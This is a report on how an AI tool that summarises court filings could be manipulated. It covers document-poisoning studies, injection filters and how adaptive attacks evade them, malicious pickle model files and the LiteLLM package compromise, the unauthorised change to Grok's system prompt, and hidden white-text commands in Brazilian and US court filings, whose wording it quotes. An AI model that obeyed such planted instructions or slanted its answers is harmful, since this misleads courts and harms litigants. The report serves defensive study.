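In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer legal questions when the legal documents they are given have been altered. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered them without documents, with the correct documents and with altered ones. The altered documents changed details such as dates, scope and the relation between provisions, but never stated the wrong answer outright.

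| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

The two stronger models scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing, so the altered documents steered them towards wrong answers even though the prompt allowed them to disregard misleading material. Altering only a fifth of the material cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4% to 35.7%.

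Molfetta and colleagues concluded that models defer to false authority more readily in law than in medicine. Their figures support this for Gemini and the two GPT-OSS models, but the other four scored lower with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones. Dependence on documents is also partly desirable, because a court wants its tool to follow the statute it retrieves over what the model learned in training. Much of the protection therefore has to come from keeping the statutes genuine.

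In that experiment, the researchers gave the documents directly to the model, but in a real retrieval system, a planted document first has to rank highly in a search. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested this with search models, which find and rank passages, and with language models that grade each passage's relevance. When they put the search query three times at the start of a passage of random words, five search models ranked the passage first in 23% to 48% of searches. GPT-4o, used as a relevance grader, almost never gave such passages a high score.

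GPT-4o was much worse at grading good passages when they contained one unrelated sentence. When that sentence came at the start, the model still gave the passage a perfect score 53% of the time and one of the top two scores 98% of the time. An attacker could therefore attach a false statement to an otherwise useful precedent. Trained classifiers often missed the insertions too, as did grading with a more carefully worded prompt.

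A forged amendment can be even harder to catch. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added fabricated amendment notices to a collection of building regulations. They tested three notices, running each one three times in each of two versions of the collection. All 18 answers cited the forged notice and said that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original rule. In one case, the answer gave the true minimum stair width of 800 millimetres as the old rule and 900 millimetres as the current one.

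None of these attacks counted as successful under the experiment's strict measure, because the true figure still appeared in each answer. Of the 18 answers, 10 were graded correct and the other 8 partly correct. A court that checked its tool only by looking for the right statute or figure could also miss such attacks, so it would also need to check which rule the answer presents as in force.

*RAGuard* (2026) proposes two layers of defence against false documents. The first trains the search model on poisoned examples so that it ranks them lower, and the second filters the search results before the model writes an answer. The design assumes that the genuine document is still in the collection, so it doesn't cover an insider who deletes a precedent. Nor does it cover an attacker who floods the collection with irrelevant documents to push useful ones out of the results. Its experiments poisoned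 5% to 30% of the collection, which would mean at least 5,000 forgeries in a court's collection of 100,000 documents, whereas the building regulations test needed only one forged notice per question.

### From exam questions to court documents

Grading tasks and multiple-choice questions are convenient because researchers can count changed answers automatically, which is much harder with summaries. These tests resemble court work in one important way, in that the system reads material from someone with an interest in the result. They are less useful for predicting how often a hidden instruction would alter a real summary.

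AI systems also make many errors in longer legal writing when no one has attacked them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several systems the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. None produced a consistent judgment based on the right law, and every system received zero points for its use of legal provisions. Some cited statutes that did not exist. Before suspecting manipulation, an investigator who finds such a mistake in a court document would therefore need to know how often the unaltered system makes it.

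Contract review comes closer to the court's situation, because the tool reads a long document drafted by the opposing side. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, studied 683 commercial contracts from their company's review service and 510 from a public collection. They inserted instructions telling an automated reviewer to give a false answer, omit a topic or rely on only one clause. Some instructions were direct commands, and others read like ordinary contract terms.

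Injection filters are small models that flag suspicious text before the main model reads it. At their default settings, four of the 11 filters tested flagged between 43% and 100% of the clean contracts. When adjusted to flag 1% of clean documents, the most accurate filter caught 38% of the attacks in the company's contracts. A simple search for five typical attack phrases caught 22%, with almost no false alarms. No filter both caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than this search.

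The filters mostly reacted to familiar wording. Adding a well-known attack phrase to a sentence raised the scores sharply, whatever the sentence asked for. Seven of the 11 filters gave lower scores to instructions addressed to an AI system than to the same instructions addressed to "you". Filters also missed some attacks when other text surrounded them. One filter flagged three of four blunt attacks when they were tested alone, but only 2% of the contracts containing them.

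Larger language models did much better as filters. Heimann and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether each passage contained text meant to manipulate an automated reader. Opus always rated the altered contract more suspicious than the clean version. Haiku came close, but it also flagged 80% of contracts containing a harmless request to include the agreement's date in every summary. When Opus reviewed everything Haiku had flagged, the pair caught 90% of the attacks, raised no false alarms and cost less than a sixth as much as Opus alone.

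The true rate of false alarms may be higher than zero. Haiku's reported rates of 1.67% and 5.00% correspond to one and three contracts in 60, which suggests that the language models were tested on only 60 clean contracts from each collection. Finding no false alarms in 120 contracts is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%, which would mean 250 false alarms in 10,000 petitions.

Heimann and colleagues measured only whether the filters detected an attack, not whether the reviewing model would have followed the attacker's instructions. They also did not test text hidden in tiny or background-coloured type. A court can look for hidden text by comparing what a page displays with what the software extracts, but this won't reveal an instruction written openly as a contract term.

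### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence that works well against a fixed list of attacks can fail against attacks designed to get past it. Maloyan and Namiot tested three filters on a fixed command and on attacks improved by automatic search. One filter measured how predictable the text was, another looked for known phrases, and the third used a trained classifier. The researchers also tested groups of different models that decided by majority vote or median score.

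| Defence | What the figure measures | Fixed command | Attack improved by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability filter | Attacks that escaped detection | 45.3% | 58.4% |
| Phrase filter | Attacks that escaped detection | 32.1% | 63.7% |
| Trained classifier | Attacks that escaped detection | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| All three filters | Attacks that escaped detection | 18.5% | 42.1% |
| Five different models | Attacks that changed the result | 18.7% | 26.8% |
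| Seven different models | Attacks that changed the result | 12.4% | 19.3% |

The filters often missed the same attacks. If their mistakes had been independent, only about 6% of the fixed commands would have escaped all three (0.453 × 0.321 × 0.398), but 18.5% did. The figures in the last column may be too optimistic because the search program adjusted its attacks to the grader's answers but, as far as Maloyan and Namiot described it, not to the filters. They listed long-term resistance to adaptive attackers as an open question.

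Other research has found that optimised attacks evade filters even more often. Al Masoud and colleagues report that JudgeDeceiver, which optimises the injected text, escaped two kinds of detection at least 70% of the time. One looked for unpredictable text, and the other checked whether the model could still do a simple test task after reading the suspicious passage. Heimann and colleagues did not test their pair of Claude models against an attacker who could keep trying new wording. Those models also read the hostile text, so an attacker could try to inject instructions into them too.

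Using several models costs more, and a court can't combine summaries by majority vote as it can scores. It could instead have different models summarise the same petition and ask a clerk to look into any argument that appears in only some of the summaries. An attack would then have to work on all the models to remove an argument unnoticed.

Some defences try to change how the model treats untrusted text. The software can put clear marks around the petition, or developers can train the model to ignore commands inside it. Maloyan and Namiot describe StruQ, which separates instructions and data into different channels, but did not test it. Al Masoud and colleagues report that *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which covered 15 attacks and 8 defences, found that changing the prompt template alone could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A court that rewords its standing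 instructions should therefore repeat its injection tests.

Marks and extra training still depend on the model's learned tendency to treat the petition as material rather than as instructions, so neither guarantees that it will. Restricting what the tool can do offers firmer protection against some kinds of harm. If the summariser has no access to email or other cases, a hidden instruction can't make it send out a sealed file. But the tool must still read the petition and write the summary, so a litigant could still use a hidden instruction to have an argument left out.

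## Recorded cases of altered models and AI services

The attackers who tampered with public model files and AI software in 2025 and 2026 mostly used the altered models and packages to try to get passwords and control of other people's computers, whereas the researchers in the experiments above wanted to change a model's answers.

### Model files that run code

In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that could give a stranger control of a computer. Both contained a file in pickle, a common format for saving data from Python programs.

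A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python follows to rebuild saved data. Some instructions supply a number or build a list, and others call a named function. A legitimate model file might call a function that reassembles a block of weights, but whoever writes the file can instead name a function that runs system commands. Python calls the function while loading the file, before the model receives any input.

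The commands in these two files opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and runs the commands it receives. Hugging Face checks uploads with Picklescan, a program that searches for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but Picklescan flagged neither file. ReversingLabs thought one likely reason was that the attacker had compressed the files with 7z instead of ZIP, which PyTorch normally uses.

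The files were also broken partway through, which exposed another weakness in Picklescan. It checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python runs each instruction as it reads it. ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless pickle file that wrote a short text to the disk. Picklescan flagged the intact file. The researchers then inserted one byte just before the end, and Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. When they loaded the broken file, Python still wrote the text to the disk before stopping with an error.

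ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. ReversingLabs didn't say when the models were uploaded, so its account doesn't show how long they went unnoticed. They may not have harmed anyone, since PyTorch's usual loading function could not open the 7z files and neither model imitated a popular one. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the technique.

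In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described two more pickle files that an automated scan of recent uploads to Hugging Face had found. When loaded in a controlled test, the files ran commands, read sensitive files, contacted outside servers and collected environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. The site had already flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes other PyTorch files on the site that ran system commands when loaded.

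Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, that leaves out the instructions. Each file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loading program copies them into memory without calling any function named in the file. If the court's software accepted only safetensors files, it would have refused all the files described here. Since early 2025, PyTorch has also restricted pickle files by refusing functions outside an approved list unless the user turns this protection off.

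Neither measure protects against altered weights, because a safetensors file can store a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. Some models also come with separate Python programs, which the court would have to inspect or refuse. Signing would have stopped these files only if the court accepted signatures from a short list of known publishers.

### The LiteLLM and Telnyx packages

LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. It often holds the access keys for the user's accounts with those companies, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. That month they also published malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service, on PyPI.

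PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces both attacks to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. The malicious Trivy release exposed a token, a credential for publishing new versions of a package. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from Mozilla.ai, says that the attackers uploaded LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's public source code on GitHub. A reviewer who read that code would therefore have found nothing wrong.

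One malicious version of LiteLLM contained a small file that Python runs every time it starts, even if the running program never uses LiteLLM. The file searched for access keys and tried to spread to other servers. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, listed some of the files it looked for, including database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets.

The malware had a bug that crashed a machine, and this led to its discovery. In a later post, Willison (2026) described how Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, used Claude to help examine a fresh copy in an isolated environment. They found the startup file and its disguised code. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in all, and gave these times for the two attacks:

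| Interval | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

In that time, the malicious versions of LiteLLM were downloaded from PyPI more than 119,000 times. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been about 258,000 installations in total, so roughly 46% fetched a malicious version. The rest presumably specified an older version. The number of victims is unknown because automated systems can download the same package many times a day.

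A lock file would have protected most users. It lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, so the installer would have kept fetching the earlier, clean release. A list of version numbers alone is weaker because the installer can't use it to check whether a package's contents have changed.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age, such as three days. Both attacks ended within four hours, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked them. However, a cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, and it helps only if somebody else discovers the malware before it ends.

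Both projects have since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones. The system also produces provenance attestations, which could have exposed a direct upload like the one to LiteLLM.

If the court's summarising tool had installed the malicious LiteLLM, the model's files would still have matched their signed manifest. The malware would have started before any hash-checking program that used the same Python installation, and could in principle have interfered with the check. The malware's known purpose was theft, but a library that passes petitions to a model and returns summaries could also alter the petitions or the summaries.

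### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that it did so even when they asked about unrelated subjects.

xAI blamed a change to Grok's system prompt, or standing instructions. According to the company's statement, quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, someone made the change without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. It directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quoted xAI as saying that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

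xAI reversed the change to Grok's prompt and said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where, IT-Online reported, the public could comment on every change. The new checks on employees suggest that an insider was responsible, but xAI did not name anyone or say what happened to those involved. The Decoder noted that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

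This account comes from xAI itself. Some users asked Grok what its instructions had been, but its replies are poor evidence because language models can invent such details. A record of when each change to the prompt was made, and which user account made it, would be much stronger evidence.

By xAI's account, nobody altered the model's weights, so hashes of the weights would have matched and a cryptographic proof of inference would have confirmed that the genuine model produced the answers. The company could have prevented the change by having its servers refuse any system prompt that two people hadn't signed. A court could do the same for its summarising tool, whose instructions its staff can edit.

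Publishing the prompt is a weaker safeguard. Outsiders can criticise the published text but can't tell whether the servers are using it. To show that they are, the company would need to include the prompt's hash in an attestation. Publication also does little against an instruction that somebody adds at night and removes an hour later.

Users noticed the change to Grok within hours because the chatbot kept bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction to slant only its answers to questions about South Africa would have been harder to notice. A court's tool has far fewer users, and a clerk who receives one summary may have nothing to compare it with.

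### Altered image processing in phone apps

Software usually prepares an input before passing it to a model. For example, a phone app may resize or rotate a photograph, and an error at this stage can spoil the result even if the model is intact. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI that runs on phones and other small devices, describes an attack on this stage that succeeded against 81.56% of 320 apps.

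For *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 517 Android apps from Google Play, 320 of which used ML Kit, Google's toolkit for tasks such as detecting faces. The researchers unpacked each app and looked for the code that turns a photograph into the model's input. Developers often disguise their code by renaming its parts, but this leaves certain numbers unchanged, such as the codes for image formats, so the researchers searched for those numbers. They then changed settings such as the image's height, width or rotation and rebuilt the app, without needing to know anything about the model.

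The researchers inserted the code into 261 of the 320 apps, which gives the 81.56% figure. They tested the effect on only a random selection of the altered apps, most of which could not perform their AI task properly with any input. The attack made apps fail in general, which is easier than producing a chosen wrong answer and much easier to notice.

No real user received these apps. An attacker would have to persuade people to install an altered copy. Sang and colleagues assumed this would happen through unofficial app stores, which seldom check whether an app is genuine. Android requires a signature on every app, but an attacker can sign the altered copy with a different key. Someone who already has the genuine app can't install that copy as an update, but a new user may not notice the difference. An online service could refuse to work with apps that lack the developer's signature.

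Tsiatsikas and colleagues also describe DeepPayload, which inserts a backdoor into a finished model without retraining. Its developers succeeded in doing this with 54 of 116 real Android apps. A hash of the model file would reveal this change, but detecting the one made by Sang and colleagues requires checking the whole app.

The corresponding stage in the court's tool is the program that extracts text from a PDF. Someone could alter it to drop the last page of certain petitions, and the model would accurately summarise what remained. The court's signed manifest should therefore cover the extraction program too.

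### The dispute over Anthropic's influence on Claude

A customer may also object to restrictions that the vendor openly builds into a model. In March 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws after the company refused to relax contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld one of the designations by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind the designation covers the risk that someone may sabotage an information system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over a military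 operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority relied on these restrictions and doubts, and did not find that Anthropic had secretly altered the model.

The judges disagreed about whether the law requires bad intent. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" as skilful control, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor could become a security risk by being willing and able to enforce its own contract.

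Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed with the ruling and was considering options including review by the full appeals court, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

A month before the appeals ruling, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the parallel designation under the other law as unconstitutional retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. She found this inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its software.

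A court buying a summarising tool can limit what the vendor changes after approval by running its own copy of the model and recording its hash. The vendor then can't replace the model unnoticed or switch it off remotely. But any restrictions from training remain in that copy, so the court has to find them through testing before it approves the tool.

### Undiscovered cases and the frequency of tampering

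The LiteLLM malware and the change to Grok were discovered because they caused obvious problems. According to Mozilla.ai's post, the malware could have gone undetected for days without the bug. Researchers found the malicious model files because they were looking for malicious code. A summary altered to omit one defence would not crash a machine, and a scanner for malicious code would not detect it.

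The number of recorded cases is a poor guide to the number of actual ones, because nobody knows what fraction investigators discover. Twenty recorded cases would imply about 200 actual ones if investigators discover one in ten, but about 20,000 if they discover one in a thousand. The discovery rate probably also differs greatly between malware and subtle changes to a model's behaviour.

Records can also exaggerate the problem. They may include trial files that never harmed anyone, and ReversingLabs points out that code inside a pickle file isn't always malicious. An improved scanner will find more bad files even if attackers upload no more than before. The number of models on a public site is also a poor denominator for a rate, because many may never be used in a working system.

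Disclosure depends partly on who sees the fault. Grok's answers appeared in public, so xAI had to explain them. The operator of a private system may not know about a fault or may deny it, as happened with the Horizon accounting system in British post offices. The earlier backdoor scanner example assumed that 1% of models have a backdoor, and these records are not enough to improve that estimate.

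## Hidden instructions found in court filings

Hidden instructions in court filings are easier to document than altered models because the filing stays in the case record and a judge who punishes the person responsible has to give reasons. Courts in Brazil and the United States issued such rulings several times in 2026. The best-known ruling concerns a petition filed in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará.

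### The Parauapebas petition

Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* quotes in full an instruction hidden in a worker's petition in white type on a white background. The instruction, addressed in capitals to "artificial intelligence", was to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever command the AI received. The worker claimed that his employer had kept him off the books for three years, and his lawyers valued the claim at R$842,500.87. The employer neither answered the claim nor came to the hearing.

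On 12 May 2026, Judge Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior fined the two lawyers who had signed the petition 10% of the claim's value, or about R$84,250, payable to the federal government. He also reported them to the state bar and to the regional labour court's disciplinary office. The worker won part of his claim and paid none of the fine. The judge reasoned that only a lawyer may draft a petition, and that the worker had neither the technical knowledge nor access to the drafting.

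Brazil's code of civil procedure allows fines of up to 20% of a claim's value for conduct that offends the dignity of the court, but it exempts lawyers and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge ruled that the exemption protects lawyers' independence when they represent clients, and does not cover a lawyer who acts as "an agent of sabotage". Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of another state's bar, considers this reasoning sound. A higher court could read the exemption more literally and leave any punishment to the bar.

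The lawyers disputed the fine. Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, reports that they said the command was meant to "protect the client from AI itself". The wording fits that aim poorly, because an AI that obeyed would have opposed the worker's claim less thoroughly without reading it more accurately. The lawyers could also have stated any concern about AI in black type that the judge and the employer would have seen.

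### Who found the text

Published accounts differ on whether software or a person discovered the sentence. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* credits the court's AI in its headline, but quotes a post by the law professor Vladimir Aras saying that the judge identified it. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*, based on a machine translation of the ruling, says that "the system identified" the text while the judge was reviewing the petition in Galileu, the labour courts' AI tool.

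The two accounts that follow the ruling most closely suggest that a person found the hidden text. Sagin writes that the court noticed formal anomalies in the document and revealed the text by changing the font colour. Lerer, who summarises the 15-page ruling in *When Text Became a Weapon*, places the discovery when Galileu processed the petition, but says that a court clerk changed the colour.

A person therefore exposed the sentence, probably while working with Galileu. The tool's output may have prompted the check, for instance by repeating the sentence, but neither Sagin nor Lerer describes an automatic alarm. Other courts that use Galileu should not assume from this case that it will catch hidden commands.

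### The intended target of the command

The judge treated the sentence as an attack on the court's AI, but its wording suggests it was aimed at a chatbot that the employer's lawyer might use. In Brazilian procedure, the defendant, not the court, files the *contestação* (the answer to a claim) and challenges the other side's documents. If the lawyer had given the petition to a chatbot and asked for a draft defence, the chatbot might have produced a weak answer that left the worker's documents unchallenged.

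*Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), a newsletter from the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, likewise reads the command as an attempt to make any AI tool prepare a superficial defence. Sagin thinks the command could have affected the employer, the employer's lawyer or the court. A model helping a judge draft a decision might conceivably interpret "contest superficially" as a reason to examine the claim less closely, but only on a loose reading of the sentence.

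The lawyers owed good faith to both the employer and the court, so which one the hidden instructions targeted makes little difference to whether the lawyers broke the rules. The target matters more for protection, because a filter on the court's server doesn't protect an opposing lawyer who downloads the original PDF and uploads it to a chatbot. Sagin advises lawyers to first copy all the text in an opponent's PDF into a plain text editor, which makes white type readable within seconds.

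DOL's *Decisão judicial do Pará sobre uso de IA vira referência nos EUA* (2026) reported in October that a Pará court decision on AI use had become a reference in a US case. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) issued its technical note on hidden commands four weeks after the ruling.

### A Connecticut court that used no AI

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, a plaintiff without a lawyer, filed a motion in Connecticut's Superior Court that contained hidden text. He had sued the New York Bariatric Group the previous October, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. The motion asked the court to reverse the chief clerk's refusal of his request for a default, which is a finding against a defendant who has failed to respond as required.

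Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, found the instructions in white 3-point type in the court's public copy of the filing. They told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and work towards "remediation". According to the decision quoted by Techdirt, Elliott repeated the text beneath the heading and at the end so that a model would encounter it several times.

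Someone working for the court noticed, without using software, that two of Elliott's filings had more white space than the others and examined them closely. Judge Walter Spader Jr. wrote that the court does not use AI to process documents. He ordered Elliott to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. Elliott's reply contained more white text, this time nonsense. On the morning of the hearing, Elliott filed two more documents, one with a hidden greeting and the other with a hidden link to a video.

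In a 14-page decision, Spader praised the honest use of AI, which he thought could help people who cannot afford a lawyer present a readable case to a court, but he objected to the secrecy. A filing's integrity, he wrote, depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". The opposing party cannot answer an argument it does not know about. Spader compared the hidden text to a party arranging for an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror.

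This reasoning applies whether or not the court has an AI tool, so Spader could punish the attempt even though no model had read the filing. Elliott lost the right to file electronically, a sanction that suits the method because white text leaves no mark on a printed page.

Elliott called the filing an "audit" of the court's systems. In an email to Koebler, Elliott argued that either the court used no AI and would never discover the instruction, or an AI system would encounter it and confirm that the court used AI. The first prediction was wrong because the court used no AI and a person still discovered the instruction. Elliott also left out the outcome that makes hidden instructions dangerous, in which the model follows the instruction and nobody notices.

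Elliott's instruction differed from a genuine test because it asked for support on a disputed motion in a live case. A tester would get the court's permission first and use a dummy case. The tester could ask the model to include a harmless, unusual word in its output, which would show that a model had followed the instruction but would not favour either party.

### Lower courts in Brazil

Several other cases came to light after the Parauapebas ruling became public. On 19 May, a judge in São Paulo asked a lawyer to explain white text in a petition against a bank. The text instructed any AI agent to grant free legal aid and any urgent order requested, and to summon the bank, on the ground that all the documents were present. The lawyer had filed the petition in 2025, so the text had been in the record for at least four months. According to Tavares, the court said it found the text through "supervised"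 use of its own AI tools. The lawyer's firm said that many people helped produce its documents and that it was investigating where the text had come from.

Ten days later, a judge in Ibirité, in Minas Gerais, fined a lawyer R$8,100 over a hidden command in a case against another bank, BMG. The command appeared on all 20 pages of an appeal and told "Chat" to favour the claimant over the bank in any summary. The bank's lawyers found it and told the court. Of the known commands, this is the closest to an attack on the imaginary summarising tool used as an example here.

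In June, a judge in Sousa, in the state of Paraíba, imposed fines totalling R$32,800 on a lawyer for inserting hidden commands, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reported on 30 June that an appeal judge had refused the lawyer's request to suspend the decision.

Rondônia Dinâmica reported that the bar association in Rondônia had temporarily suspended a lawyer from practice after a court decision described hidden commands in a petition. The bar's president acted before the court's formal notice arrived, citing the gravity of the allegations and the public reaction. The suspension was a precaution pending disciplinary proceedings, and the state bar council still had to confirm it. Even a temporary suspension could cost the lawyer more than most of the fines, and this one began before the bar had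 decided whether the allegations were true.

### The Supreme Court and the Superior Court of Justice

Brazil's Supreme Court detected its first case of hidden instructions in September. The court's technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to two identical hidden passages in an appeal for a public employee who had lost her appointment. According to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, the hidden text had a title about "strong arguments" for granting the appeal, followed by more than 400 words that set out the lawyer's case and suggested how the court should rule.

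The lawyer admitted hiding the text and said his client had not known about it. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not considered his argument. When online voting opened on 25 September, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage. Zanin, who said he does not use AI to analyse cases, also referred the lawyer to the bar and to federal prosecutors.

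Much of that hidden passage would have been ordinary advocacy had it been visible, since lawyers routinely tell courts why an appeal should succeed and what the ruling should be. The offence was giving a machine arguments that the other side could not see, which is close to Spader's objection in Connecticut. A court that looked only for commands such as "ignore your instructions" could miss a passage like this one.

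A few days later, Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden command in a petition. The lawyer represented a defendant in the cases over the attack on government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023 (Pontes, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, 2026). Moraes held that the command went beyond the regular use of AI tools (Terra, *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/01 por "prompt oculto"*, 2026). He also notified the bar and ordered immediate compliance with a non-prosecution agreement reached with the prosecutor general's office (Jornal de Brasília, *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto em petição ao STF*, 2026). In November, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) described a Supreme Court fine over an instruction in small type for a tool to refuse commands from GPT.

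The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most non-constitutional questions of federal law, looked for such text more systematically. It opened an internal inquiry on 20 May. By August it was using machines bought for AI work to check filings for prompt injection, according to the minutes in STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026). *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported on 11 November that the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. Justice Luis Felipe Salomão said that all the systems in daily use had barriers against this kind of fraud.

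### How courts found the commands

The table covers the cases in which published accounts describe the discovery.

| Case | Who or what found the text | Reported consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas | Court staff, by changing the font colour | Fine of about R$84,250; referral to the bar |
| São Paulo | The court, using its own AI tools | Demand for an explanation |
| Ibirité | The opposing bank's lawyers | Fine of R$8,100 |
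| Connecticut | Someone at the court who noticed odd white space | Loss of electronic filing |
| Supreme Court, September | The court's technology office | Two votes for a fine of R$3,242; referral to the bar and prosecutors |

Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to look for hidden instructions, because their client stands to lose if one works. They may also read a filing more closely than a clerk who handles hundreds. In the Parauapebas case, however, the employer had no lawyer, so only the court could have found the instruction. A court that relies on opponents to report hidden text would leave parties without lawyers unprotected, and they are often already at a disadvantage.

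AI can also help find hidden instructions. A language model reads white text as easily as black, so a clerk can ask it whether a petition contains text addressed to an AI. Shortly after the Parauapebas ruling, Sagin's assessment was that most Brazilian courts relied on human review and logs and had no technical filter for incoming PDFs. The STJ's work from August suggests that at least one large court has since added such checks.

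### Harm, and what the courts punished

None of these accounts shows that a hidden command changed a ruling. In Parauapebas, nobody prepared a defence that the command could have weakened. The Connecticut court had no AI to manipulate, and Zanin said he used none for his analysis. In Ibirité, the bank's lawyers reported the text. Even if the São Paulo court had granted legal aid, that would not show the command had worked, since judges often grant it on ordinary grounds.

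The courts therefore punished attempts. The Parauapebas judge said this most clearly, ruling that the offence is complete when a lawyer files a document containing the command, even if the command has no effect. Sagin reports that the judge still set the penalty at half the maximum percentage, partly because the employer had filed no defence and so had suffered no concrete harm.

Courts that punish the attempt avoid a difficult investigation. To show that a hidden command altered a summary, an expert would have to reconstruct the original set-up, then run the petition through it many times with the command and many times without it. If, for example, the summary omitted the bank's main defence in 60 of 100 runs with the command and 5 of 100 without it, the command would be the likely cause. Nobody reported running such a test in these cases.

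A fine paid to the government does not help a litigant who has already lost because of a distorted summary. To seek a new ruling, that litigant would still need evidence of the manipulation. Sagin notes that Brazilian judges must give adequate reasons for their decisions, and that proof of significant manipulation could support an argument for annulling one.

The size of a fine is also a poor measure of how dangerous the command was. The Parauapebas fine was about 26 times the one Zanin and Moraes voted for, mainly because the judge calculated it as a percentage of a large claim. Criminal penalties are less certain. Some Brazilian scholars think hidden commands could count as procedural fraud, which carries three months to two years in detention, but Sagin calls the question contested.

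### Why the known cases are crude

The known commands were easy to recognise once somebody looked. Most used white type, and several addressed "artificial intelligence", an "AI model" or "Chat". Changing the font colour or copying the text into another program revealed them, and in Connecticut the unexplained gaps on the page were enough to expose them.

Other ways of hiding text leave fewer visible signs. Sagin's examples include text outside the visible page and characters that take up no space. Simple tools can detect the invisible characters, but only if someone runs them. Lerer adds patterns in spacing and word order chosen to influence a model, though none of the reported cases used these.

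An attacker can word a command like ordinary legal text instead of hiding it, as in Heimann and colleagues' contract experiments. The people courts have caught may therefore be less skilled than any they have missed. The recorded cases are also consistent with there being few skilled attackers, since a lawyer who could disguise a command well may not want to risk a career by doing so.

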